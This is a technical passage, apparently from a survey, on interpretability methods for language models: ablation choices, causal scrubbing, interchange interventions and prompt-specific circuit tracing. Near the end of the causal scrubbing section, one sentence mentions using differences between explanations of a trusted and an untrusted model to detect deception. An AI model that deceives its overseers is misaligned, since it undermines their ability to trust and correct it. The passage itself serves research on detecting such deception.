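Taking replacement activations from general text seems to require the least knowledge. The experimenter doesn't have to suspect that repetition matters, because most passages lack it. But most passages also lack nearly everything else about the prompt, so the replacement removes that too.

Suppose the component has a second flag for "the next word should be a name", which also adds 2 to the logit of the right answer. Every ABC prompt calls for a name, so the second flag cancels and the measured effect is still 2. If the replacement comes from general text, and only 5% of that text calls for a name at that point, the second flag adds 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 and the total rises to 3.7. More than half of the effect then has nothing to do with the repeated name, and a researcher can't tell this from the total. Using the logit difference would cancel the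 second flag, as it did for the invented IOI head that signals a name, but the researcher would have to know which two answers to compare.

Li and Janson give an example of the same problem in real prompts. Greater-than prompts all follow one template, so a random pair differs only in the noun and the years, and resampling does relatively little damage. IOI prompts follow several templates, so a sentence about Alice and Bob finding a bone at the store may receive activations from one in which Charlie and David have a long argument. Almost every position holds a different word, and the damage is much greater, although the task and the distribution have not changed. Resampling within one template would reduce the damage, but it requires someone to have defined the templates.

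Larger changes are also harder to interpret. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates include interactions between components, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations. At the extreme, the damage might depend only on the size and location of the change.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tested for this in image classifiers. They mean-ablated one block at a time, using averages over 256 assorted photographs, and recorded the drop in accuracy on 50,000 images. Then they applied a change of exactly the same size at the same place, but shuffled its numbers so that it no longer corresponded to what the block had computed.

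In the smallest version of MambaVision, which mixes attention with Mamba layers, the shuffled change did almost the same damage as the real one. The average difference was between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points, compared with a drop of about 0.34 points from ablating a block. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, real ablation caused a drop up to 4.2 points larger than its shuffled version did. Ablating a single block in MambaVision does so little damage that a large difference was unlikely, so the result does not show that the blocks carry no information. The control is still useful when ablating over a broad distribution, because it can be run without knowing what the component represents.

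The choice of replacement matters less when the question is broad. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) removed neurons from several models to see how general performance declined. In a vision transformer, zero and mean ablation did not differ significantly, and resampling was only slightly worse. Performance depended far more on which neurons were removed than on what replaced them. According to the paper, circuit researchers usually resample within a specific task that already has a prompt template. The template there specifies most of what stays constant.

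### Removing an answer or supplying another

A random draw removes the original information and also adds new information, which can mislead the model. Li and Janson call the removal "deletion" and the misleading addition "spoofing". They imagine a classifier that sees only two inputs, x and x′, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without information from that component, a sensible model would give each answer a probability of one half, for a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead receives its activation from x′ while the model processes x, the model is certain of the wrong answer and the divergence is infinite.

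Miller and colleagues found a similar difference in a task where Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With every component's activation replaced by its mean, the model was right about a third of the time, as one would expect if it had lost the information and was guessing. With activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was right 0% of the time, as one would expect if it had received the wrong sport. Drawing the replacement athlete at random from all athletes would sometimes supply the right sport by chance.

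Ahmad and colleagues put the different replacements on one scale. Take a true statement and its false partner, and let m be the midpoint of a neuron's activations on the two. For the statement x, a replacement value r has the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{r - m}{a(x) - m}$$

The dose of a replacement is its difference from the midpoint of the two paired activations, divided by the clean activation's difference from that midpoint. The clean activation therefore has a dose of 1, the midpoint has a dose of 0 and removes the signal, and the partner prompt's activation has a dose of −1 and reverses it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and −2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 2. Zero ablation on the true statement has a dose of (0 − 2)/(6 − 2) = −0.5, which reverses the signal at half strength. The mean over a dataset in which three quarters of the statements are true is 4,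 which has a dose of +0.5 and leaves half of the signal.

A researcher comparing the two ablations might conclude that their results for the neuron conflict, when the ablations only changed it by different amounts. But Ahmad and colleagues need the matched pair to place a replacement on the scale, and random replacement was supposed to make that pair unnecessary.

### What happened to the IOI circuit's 87%

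Miller and colleagues measured how much the score of a known circuit depends on the choices a researcher makes when ablating everything outside it. They list six such choices, including which value to insert, whether to replace a component's whole output or only single connections, and whether to treat token positions separately. No two of the seven earlier studies they examined had made all the same choices.

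The IOI circuit's score of 87% came from replacing whole heads with averages over ABC prompts, except at the positions where the circuit uses them. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and changed the test:

- Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score. With positions treated separately, which best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the intact model did.
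- Resampling from ABC prompts gave lower scores than averaging over them, although for individual connections the difference was not statistically significant.
- Ablating at every position lowered the score. Some combinations of choices put it below 0%, which means that the circuit preferred the wrong name.
- Averaging over more ABC prompts steadily raised the score. The original study used about seven for each template. An average over so few probably still contains traces of their particular names, which would act as a weak wrong signal.

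There is no simple correction for these differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, on their copying task, keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Miller and colleagues saw the opposite when they moved from heads to connections.

The average also conceals wide variation between individual sentences, a few of which scored in the tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the intact model barely prefers the right name, because that preference is the score's denominator. Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues might have trusted their circuit less or included different connections if they had used a different test.

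### When position is part of the task

Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what the task is. Miller and colleagues show this with one of the tiny transformers on which ACDC had done badly when replacement activations came from corrupted prompts and perfectly when they were zeros. The transformer runs the X-Proportion program, which outputs the share of characters so far that are "x" at each position. For "y, x, z, x, w" the right output is 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

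Because other researchers had compiled this program directly into the network's weights, Miller and colleagues could check what every connection does. The connection from the input to the attention head matters only because it carries each token's position. The third token is in third place whatever the letters are, so a replacement from another input changes nothing that the head uses. Under resample ablation, the connection therefore does not belong in the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the positions, so the circuit has to include the connection.

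Conmy and colleagues had scored ACDC and two other search methods against the connections needed under zero ablation, although the searches themselves used or approximated resampling. Miller and colleagues adapted the other two methods to work on connections, as ACDC does, and scored all three against the connections needed under resampling. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly. The methods had appeared to fail because the searches and the reference circuit were based on different kinds of replacement.

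The researcher has to decide whether finding the position counts as part of the task, since a set of clean prompts does not settle it. Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to IOI. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if that decision is taken as given. This is reasonable, but zero ablation may also bring in components that only supply a constant that later layers depend on. The researcher would then have to separate these from the components involved in the decision to output a name.

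### Two circuits with nothing in them

A broad average can also contain the answer. *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) studied a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data points. The researchers looked for the circuit behind each mathematical operation, such as addition or the sine function. For mean ablation, they averaged each component's activation over 1,000 equations from the model's training data. They then searched for the smallest set of components that kept the model's accuracy on an operation with every other component set to its mean.

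For addition and multiplication, the smallest set was empty because the model still produced these operations well enough to pass with every searched component at its average. Van Breda and Acar explain that both operations are so common in the training data that the model defaults to them when it lacks other information. In terms of the toy case, p is close to 1 and the ablation removes almost nothing. The empty circuit shows that the average activation was enough to produce addition, not that the model adds without using any components.

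Van Breda and Acar therefore used only corrupted inputs for these two operations. They replaced the operation with each possible alternative, except closely related ones, and averaged the resulting activations. They call this resample patching, although it is closer to mean ablation over a hand-picked set. They also had to decide which operations could replace which.

Even replacing all components removed only part of the model's preference for addition. The model ranked the right operation first in 16% of cases, down from 93%, but still ranked it among the top three in 99%. The researchers counted the top three because the model explores several candidate formulas at once.

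For rarer operations, mean ablation worked better than the chosen contrast. Mean ablation of all components always removed the sine function from the top three, while averaging over the alternatives left it there in 24% of cases. Replacing the activation with the one for cosine alone left it there in 70%, probably because the two functions share so much. Mean ablation also gave smaller circuits for the sine function, and van Breda and Acar recommend it for every operation except the two common ones. They found these exceptions only because they first ablated the whole model to see whether the behaviour disappeared. That test requires a definition of the behaviour but not a theory of how the model produces it.

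### Learning the replacement

Instead of choosing a replacement, Li and Janson train one. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's activation with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,L(M_{a}(x),\, M(x))\,\big]$$

M(x) is the model's normal output, M_a(x) is its output with the component held at a, and L measures the difference between them, usually as KL divergence. The search starts from the mean and adjusts the constant a by gradient descent. The idea is that if the model can do nearly as well with one fixed value, it did not need the information the component normally provides.

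No replacement that ignores the current prompt can do less damage than the best constant. Resampling, for example, amounts to picking constants at random, and each does at least as much damage as the best one, so their average damage can't be lower. In the toy case, on general text with a threshold of 0.05, the readout should be 2 on 10% of prompts and 0 on the rest. Damage is measured by squared error.

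| Replacement | What the readout does | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal constant (a flag of 0) | Always 0, so wrong on 10% of prompts | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 |
| Resampling | Differs from the right value on 18% of prompts | 0.18 × 4 = 0.72 |
| Mean (a flag of 0.1) | Always 2, so wrong on 90% of prompts | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 |

For the median head or MLP on IOI, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. Li and Janson attribute the other methods' extra damage to spoofing. Optimal ablation does the least damage by construction, so these figures do not show that it ranks components correctly. Better evidence is that its ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from corrupting prompts with random distinct names, compared with 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation. But the standard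 in this comparison is itself a corruption that people designed.

The learned constant also changed how good the known circuits looked. When Li and Janson held everything outside the circuit at optimal constants, the best circuit they found of the same size as the hand-made IOI circuit did 29% less damage than the hand-made one. With the other kinds of ablation, even smaller circuits did 84 to 85% less damage than the hand-made one. Li and Janson take the smaller gap under optimal constants as support for their method, because the people who built the circuit understood the mechanism well and should have come close to the best answer. The trained constants could also be making up for missing parts of the hand-made circuit. Li and Janson saw a related risk and trained one constant per component rather than per connection, partly to avoid giving the model extra computing capacity.

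They also replaced the noise in causal tracing with a learned constant. They gave GPT-2 XL the same trained embedding for every subject, then restored five attention layers at a time at the last token. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% after noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7%, against 7.0% after noise. The effect was therefore more concentrated, and they didn't have to choose a noise amplitude, but someone still had to mark which words were the subject.

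The main advantage of optimal ablation is that it needs no matching second prompt. Li and Janson give examples where such a prompt is hard to write. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, and swapping two steps in a set of directions puts different words at most positions. A single constant that works at every position avoids this problem, and a researcher could in principle use it on ordinary text.

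But optimal ablation still needs a dataset and a loss, and choosing them involves assumptions about the task. Li and Janson define D as a distribution of examples that people have selected to capture some aspect of the model's behaviour. If D contains only prompts that repeat a name, the best constant for the toy component is a flag of 1, so the damage is zero and the component looks unimportant. Like mean ablation, optimal ablation keeps whatever is constant across D, and it learns to supply that constant even where the mean would fail to.

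The loss determines which changes in the output count as damage. Li and Janson compare the ablated model's output with the full model's rather than with the correct answers. They do this partly for the reason Conmy and colleagues gave for using KL divergence, which is that a circuit should not be able to outscore the whole model. The comparison does not require knowing the correct answers, but it counts every change in the output, relevant or not. Li and Janson also acknowledge that a trained constant might activate a mechanism the model does not normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

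One extension, which they propose but do not test, would use several learned constants instead of one. For each prompt, the component would take whichever of k values does the least damage. If the damage fell to nearly zero with a small k, the component would be doing little more than sorting prompts into k classes. In the toy case, two constants are enough on general text, one for prompts that repeat a name and one for the rest, although nobody had mentioned repetition beforehand. A person would still have to read both groups to work out what distinguished them.

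## Resampling guided by a stated hypothesis

Random replacement removes everything about a prompt that varies across the reference distribution, whether or not it matters for the task. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a more selective way to draw replacements. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about what each part of the model computes. A program then replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference. If the model still does the task, that supports the hypothesis.

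A hypothesis has three parts:

- a graph of the model, with components or groups of components as nodes
- a smaller graph of simple calculations on the input, such as "which of the two names occurs twice?"
- a map that pairs each calculation with a component

Components with no counterpart in the smaller graph count as irrelevant. The map specifies which component holds a piece of information but not how the component's numbers encode it.

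### One prompt, step by step

Here is an invented model that completes IOI sentences. The researcher's hypothesis is that component A carries the place of the repeated name (first or second in the opening pair), that component B carries the two names in order, and that component C does nothing for this task. The model then answers with the name in the other place. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is second, so the answer is the first name, "Mary". The program tests this as follows:

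1. For A, pick a random sentence in which the repeated name is also second, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". Run the model on it and save A's activation.
2. For B, pick a random sentence that opens with Mary and John in that order, such as "When Mary and John went to the office, Mary gave a book to". Save B's activation.
3. For C, pick any sentence in the dataset, such as "When Lisa and Paul went to the zoo, Lisa gave a map to". Save C's activation.
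4. Put the three activations together, let the rest of the model run, and record the answer.

If the hypothesis is right, the model still answers "Mary", even though none of the three activations came from the original sentence. The program repeats this for many prompts and draws.

With more layers, the method works backwards from the output. If A gets its input from an earlier component that also has a role in the hypothesis, the replacement for that component must agree with the sentence drawn for A, not with the original prompt.

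Suppose the researcher wrongly believes that A carries the repeated name. The program then draws sentences in which John occurs twice, including "When John and Anna went to the park, John gave a ball to", where the repeated name comes first. With A's activation from this sentence, the model rules out Mary, the first name in the original prompt, and answers "John". If John comes first in half of the sentences that repeat his name, the model is wrong on about half of the draws, and the poor score counts against the hypothesis.

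### The concept as a function

Write D for the dataset and u for the calculation paired with a component. For a prompt x, the program draws that component's replacement from

$$D_u(x) = \{x' \in D : u(x') = u(x)\}$$

The method draws from the whole dataset D for an irrelevant component. These random draws require no knowledge beyond the dataset, but draws that must agree on the concept require a function u that gives a value for every prompt. The researcher therefore has to define the concept precisely enough for a computer to apply it, but doesn't have to design a corrupted prompt or decide which ablation to run.

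Researchers can still find a circuit using random draws alone. A commenter on the Redwood Research post describes resampling one component at a time, keeping those that affect performance most, and repeating the search among the components that feed into them. Like ACDC, this method identifies a circuit but not what its parts do.

Detailed concepts may also have too few matching examples. Redwood Research point out that web text probably contains only one passage with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at 13, 46 and 234. If no other input matches, the program can't make the swap, so that part of the hypothesis goes untested. Researchers could write matching passages themselves, but they would then have to build templates again. The values must also match exactly, which is awkward for a quantity that varies continuously.

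### A test on brackets

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced, such as "(())", or unbalanced, such as "())(". From earlier work on the model, they believed that three attention heads mostly determine the answer. Two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The third checks that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket to its right. The string "())(" passes the first two heads' check but fails the third's.

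The score compares the model's loss, a measure of its errors, with its loss when its outputs are randomly paired with the right answers:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

| What the hypothesis specifies | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| What each of the three heads checks | 93% |
| The same, plus how the first two heads get their information | 88% |
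| The same as the first row, plus how the third head gets its information | 84% |
| All of these | 72% |

A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so small mistakes have more chances to do damage. The last hypothesis combines activations from up to 51 inputs.

An earlier version left out the check on the first bracket, so the first two heads only had to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. This version recovered 88%, and adding the check raised the figure to 93%. Resampling thus gave the better concept a higher score, but a researcher who had only the 88% result could not have told from it that anything was missing.

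The percentages can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. At 72%, the model's loss was 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.57. The model is very confident even when its answer is wrong, which raises the loss with shuffled answers to 4.30 and makes the 72% score look respectable. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix therefore treats the percentage as useful for comparison but not very meaningful as a fraction.

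### Correcting the account of induction heads

The second test concerned induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. After a passage about Mr Dursley, the text "Mrs. Durs" should continue with "ley". "Dursley" consists of three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". In the standard account, a head in the first layer copies information about each token one place forward, so the position of the first "ley" also records that "urs" came before it. At the second "urs", an induction head in the next layer attends to the position that follows the earlier "urs" and predicts the token there, "ley".

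An attention head matches a query from the current position against a key from each earlier position, then copies the values from the positions that match. According to the standard account, the query and value depend only on the tokens themselves, and the key depends only on the head that copies the previous token.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) tested this in a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The researchers used web text that ended at tokens after which repetition often helps predict what comes next. The model's loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when they replaced the outputs of its two induction heads with outputs from other text. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 gap, so their zero point differs from that of the bracket scores.

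| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average contribution of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let the query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads intact for the query and key | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As in 2, but simplify three of those heads for the query | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

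The standard account recovered only 35%, and the separate scores showed that the query was the weakest part. One mistake was in how the account defined a match. The induction heads compare several recent tokens, so "D" and "urs" together make a stronger match than "urs" alone. The researchers thought of this themselves rather than getting it from the scores, and they noted that earlier work had mentioned matching on several tokens. The rise from 62% to 76% supported the idea.

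The third revision scores highest partly because it allows fewer swaps. A hypothesis in which everything matters would allow none and always recover 100%. The researchers therefore made the fourth revision more specific. They had noticed that three first-layer heads mostly attend to copies of the current token, wherever these occur, so the revision treats these heads as if they attended only to the current token itself. It recovers less, 86%, but describes the heads' behavior more specifically.

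Percentages like these are hard to interpret. In a later reply to the Redwood Research post, co-author Buck Shlegeris regretted having thought otherwise. Shlegeris could not tell whether scores such as 20% and 50% meant that an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong, though a score of around 95% would have suggested that it was basically right. Neel Nanda worried that the test was too strict about what counts as a circuit. In another reply, Shlegeris described the negative results as the work's core contribution. The team gave up interpretability research a few months later, partly because of these results. Shlegeris doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and recommends judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks.

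The induction result is good evidence against the simple account, because one of the account's three parts failed badly even when tested alone. It is weaker evidence against interpretability in general, because a few revisions recovered most of the loss.

### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should not change the answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test that also makes swaps that should change it. The researcher writes a simple algorithm, the high-level model, and pairs each of its variables with part of the network. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the algorithm on a base input but sets one variable to the value it has on a second input, the source. The researcher then makes the matching swap inside the network and compares its answer with the algorithm's.

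In their example, the task is to decide whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that both contain identical shapes or both contain different ones. The algorithm checks whether the shapes in each pair are identical, then compares the two results. The base input is two triangles and two squares, so the answer is "true". In the source input, the first pair is a triangle and a square. Replacing the base value of the variable "is the first pair identical?" with the source value changes it to "false", so the algorithm now answers "false". The network should also answer "false" when the neurons paired with that variable take their activations from the source input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the algorithm and the network agree.

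In the invented IOI model, an interchange intervention could replace A's activation with the one from a sentence that repeats the first name. The hypothesis predicts that the answer would then change from "Mary" to "John". This kind of intervention can also test the claim that C carries the whole input, which passes scrubbing by default because scrubbing never replaces C under that claim. An interchange intervention would replace C, and if C does nothing, the answer would not change as predicted.

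Geiger and colleagues note that causal scrubbing uses its high-level model only to choose replacement inputs, whereas interchange interventions also change the high-level model's own variables. Both tests require the researcher to define those variables, but not always to know where the network stores them. Distributed alignment search uses the high-level model's predictions to learn which directions in a layer's activations behave like a given variable, so someone still has to supply the variable. Sparse autoencoders can learn features without a predefined variable, but matching these features to variables takes further work.

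### How a false hypothesis can pass

If John always came second in the dataset, "John is repeated" and "the second name is repeated" would select the same sentences for the prompt about Mary and John, so using the wrong hypothesis about A would make no difference on that prompt. More generally, scrubbing cannot distinguish two concepts that always occur together in the data, and it barely penalises confusing two that usually occur together. A researcher who suspects such a confusion can add sentences that separate the two concepts, as Wang and colleagues did for the name and position signals.

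Errors can also cancel. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023) gives an example with two binary digits, where the right answer is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. The model returns the first digit, so it is right half the time. The hypothesis is that it uses only the second digit. Scrubbing keeps the second digit and randomises the first, which makes the model's answer random. It is still right half the time, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Looking at the loss on each input separately would reveal the problem.

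The function that defines the concept can even include knowledge that the model lacks. In an example from the *Causal scrubbing* appendix, a model is asked for a binary digit that it cannot work out. Easy questions score 2 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, while hard questions score 10 and −20. The model guesses on easy questions and says "I don't know" on hard ones, which scores 0. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its average score is 0.25.

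Now someone claims that the model knows the answer to every hard question. For a hard question whose answer is 1, scrubbing may draw another hard question with the answer 1, on which the model outputs "I don't know". Equally often, it draws an easy question on which the model guesses 1. The average score on hard questions rises to 5, because half of the draws give the right answer. On easy questions it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because half of the draws give "I don't know". The overall average is (5 + 0.25)/2, or about 2.6, roughly ten times the model's real score, because the person who wrote the function supplied the right answers.

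Causal scrubbing also tests a hypothesis about an algorithm only in as much detail as the researcher writes down. If one node stands for "sort the list", the test cannot show which sorting method the model uses. Splitting the node into steps makes those steps testable. In one experiment, *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* used a program that adds four numbers in a fixed order, and compared hypotheses for all 24 possible orders. Swapping the first two numbers made no difference, as expected, while hypotheses that got more of the intermediate sums wrong had higher losses.

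One of the method's developers replied that the team should have presented scrubbing as a way to compute, from a hypothesis, a strong prediction that researchers then compare with the model's behavior. On this view, a failed prediction counts against the hypothesis, but a successful one does not rule out other hypotheses that make the same prediction.

### Variables without a name

The permitted replacements depend only on which prompts share a value of u, not on whether those values are "first" and "second" or 7 and 12. A hypothesis can therefore group the prompts in any way, including one that matches no familiar concept.

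Most of the induction experiments avoided concepts in a different way. Each node in the hypothesis stood for its whole input, so a relevant activation could only come from the original text. These experiments tested which routes and token positions mattered, not what the information meant.

A further revision did use an invented variable. The head that usually attends to the previous token sometimes attends to other tokens instead, so the researchers labelled each position in the text "typical" or "atypical". A position was atypical if it followed "a", "an" or certain quotation marks, or if the current token was "to" or a full stop. The program then took the head's attention pattern from another text with the same label at that position. This raised the share of loss recovered from 86% to 89%.

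A short rule defines this category, but few people would have thought of it before studying the model. The researchers also knew that the category was partly wrong, because "atypical" covers at least two behaviours. After "a", the head tends to attend two tokens back, while at "to" it attends to the previous token. The improved score supports separating typical from atypical positions, but not treating all atypical positions as alike.

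A hypothesis could replace the rule with a table that assigns each prompt to a numbered group. If the model passes the test, prompts in the same group are interchangeable at that component, at least for the model's average score on this dataset. The result does not show what the prompts in a group have in common, and the table does not cover new prompts. A program that can sort new text into groups would allow a further test on new data, even if nobody could describe its sorting criterion.

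The test also becomes easier to pass as the number of groups grows. With 1,000 prompts in two equal groups, each draw has 500 candidates. With 500 equal groups, each draw has only two candidates, one of which is the original prompt, so the model is likely to pass the test regardless of what the component does. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix mentions a budget that would limit how far a hypothesis can narrow the random draws, but leaves the details open.

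Redwood Research were especially interested in explanations that no person needs to understand. For example, a computer might search for explanations of why a weak, trusted model and a strong, untrusted one take similar actions, and use differences in the structure of those explanations to detect deception. But a computer that searches many hypotheses for a high score is likely to find false ones that score well because their errors cancel. As a safeguard, Redwood proposed letting an opponent add detail to a hypothesis and checking whether the score changes sharply. They had not worked out what to do when the opponent divides the model into parts that do not fit the original graph.

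## Tracing a circuit from a single prompt

Writing a hypothesis for causal scrubbing usually takes more knowledge of the model than writing a pair of prompts. Other researchers have reduced what must be known in advance by dropping the second prompt. They run the model on a single prompt and use its activations and weights to calculate which components contributed to the output.

### The case against hand-made contrasts

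Ferrando and Voita point out that patching works only for predictions that fit a template someone has already written. It can help explain how a model completes an IOI sentence, but not why it predicted a particular word halfway through a news article. Patching is also hardest to use on the behaviours that people understand least. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers may have no hypothesis from which to write prompt pairs for many interesting behaviours.

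Patching also cannot show which parts of a model matter in general, because patching a component that does the same thing on both prompts changes nothing. Two reasonable contrast prompts can give different results, as years ending in 00 and 01 did for the greater-than task.

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, criticize how most circuit searches intervene on a model. These searches test components one at a time, although the components of a circuit work together, and the replacement activations may be unlike anything the model would normally produce. Their method still uses interventions but learns them for all components at once.

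### Following the largest contributions

Ferrando and Voita replace patching with a calculation that they call information flow routes. It relies on the fact that every vector in the residual stream is a sum. After an attention layer, for example, the vector at a token is the one from before the layer plus a contribution from each head for each token it attended to. If the total is y and the summands are z₁, z₂ and so on, the importance of a summand depends on how close it is to the total:

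$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\; 0\big)$$

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the total is (4, 2), the sum of (5, 1), (1, 1) and (−2, 0). The total has size 6, and the three summands are at distances 2, 4 and 8 from it. Their proximities are therefore 4, 2 and 0, and their importances are 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

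The formula assigns no importance to the third summand, although the total would be (6, 2) without it. It measures how much a summand resembles the total, so it can overlook a component that cancels part of other components' output.

The search starts from the last vector at the position where the model makes its prediction. It keeps every summand whose importance is above a threshold (0.03 in the IOI experiments), then repeats the calculation for the vectors those summands came from. The researcher supplies a prompt, a position and a threshold, but doesn't need to name a wrong answer, or even the right one, because the search explains the whole final vector rather than a particular logit. The search took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 IOI prompts, while ACDC took 8 minutes.

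Because the method needs no template, Ferrando and Voita could also run it with Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences of web text. Some of the most important heads in their layers passed on information from the previous token, and others joined the pieces of words that the tokeniser had split. At the first full stop in a text, even one in an abbreviation such as "St.", most layers added almost nothing to the residual stream, and for later tokens that position worked like the marker at the start of the text. Few people would have written a contrast pair to find this.

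### The heads that are always active

On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of heads from the published circuit, but they also included several generic heads outside it that were active on almost every prompt. Ferrando and Voita then traced prompts with three different names, like those in the ABC set. The generic heads disappeared when they subtracted how often each head appeared in those routes from how often it appeared in the IOI routes.

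A trace of one prompt can therefore show what contributed to a prediction, but not which contributions are specific to the task. Suppose one head appears in the routes for 99% of IOI prompts and 98% of ABC prompts, while another appears for 80% and 20%. The first head looks more important from the IOI traces alone, and tracing more IOI prompts would not change that, because it would appear in nearly all of them too. Subtracting the ABC rate from the IOI rate gives the first head a score of 0.01 and the second a score of 0.60.

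Choosing which text's routes to subtract raises the same problem as choosing a reference distribution. For example, subtracting the routes for general web text could leave behind heads that handle names or sentences about giving.

But the researcher needs to know less before starting, because they can choose the contrast after tracing the prompt and compare the same traces with several sets of prompts. The sets don't need matching token positions, because the subtraction compares how often heads appear, not their activations. Someone could trace a puzzling prediction, notice an unfamiliar head, and only then think of text on which the head might be inactive.

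Comparing frequencies also loses information. Ferrando and Voita conclude that heads attending to the previous token are not specific to IOI, because they were important on both kinds of prompt. Yet two such heads belong to the published circuit, where they copy information about the subject's name onto the next word. On an ABC prompt, they would copy information about a different name. Patching detects this change, while frequencies show only that the heads were active on both prompts. The heads' function is general, but the model still needs the information they copy to detect the repeated name.

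A method can also rely on contrasting prompts through its definitions. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that requires no manually crafted examples. It splits each head's activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part, then uses algebra to follow the relevant part through later layers. For IOI, however, the relevant part is defined as the activation's difference from its average over the ABC prompts. For the greater-than task, the average is taken over 100 impossible completions, in which the war ends before it starts. Other researchers had already written suitable examples, so the method needed no new ones.

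Hsu and colleagues also measured relevance from zero instead. The resulting circuits were about as faithful on IOI but less faithful on the greater-than task and on a task about documenting Python code, so the contrast seems to have helped on those two tasks. With the contrast, the method recovered the published circuits better than ACDC did, and in seconds rather than hours.

Most of the methods in this section are scored against the published IOI and greater-than circuits, which were found by patching with contrasts. A high score shows that a new method can reproduce what those contrasts found, but it is weak evidence of how the method would do on a task for which no one has a contrast. A method would also lose points for correctly finding a component that the contrast had cancelled out.

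### Why a head attends where it does

Information flow routes take each head's attention as given. They can show that a name mover copied "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why it attended to "Mary" instead of "John". Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace that decision with a method called ACC++. Before normalisation, the score that a head at token d gives to token s is

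$$A'_{ds} = x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s$$

where x_d and x_s are the residual stream vectors at the two tokens and Ω is a matrix calculated from the head's weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits Ω into pairs of directions, one for each token. The head gives a high score when the two vectors are strong along paired directions. Each vector is also a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the score divides into small contributions, each from one component writing along one direction. The paper's term for these is signals.

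The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model once and find the components that directly affect the logit of interest, usually that of the right answer.
2. For each head among them, list the signals that could have made it attend where it did.
3. Rank the signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight, taking into account that tokens compete for attention.
4. Subtract the signals in that order and recalculate the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold. The subtracted signals become connections in the circuit.
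5. Repeat for the heads that sent those signals.

The threshold depends on how many tokens the head can attend to, and for IOI it was 2.5 divided by that number. At the 15th token, the threshold would be about 0.17, compared with a weight of about 0.07 for each token if attention were spread evenly. Traces of IOI prompts in GPT-2 small averaged 85 nodes and 154 connections. This is far more than the 26 heads in the published circuit, partly because a trace includes MLPs and counts a head again for each pair of tokens it connects.

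ACC++ needs only one prompt, but step 4 still compares the attention weight with what it would be without a given signal. This is close to zero ablation along a single direction, so the comparison includes anything that a component always writes.

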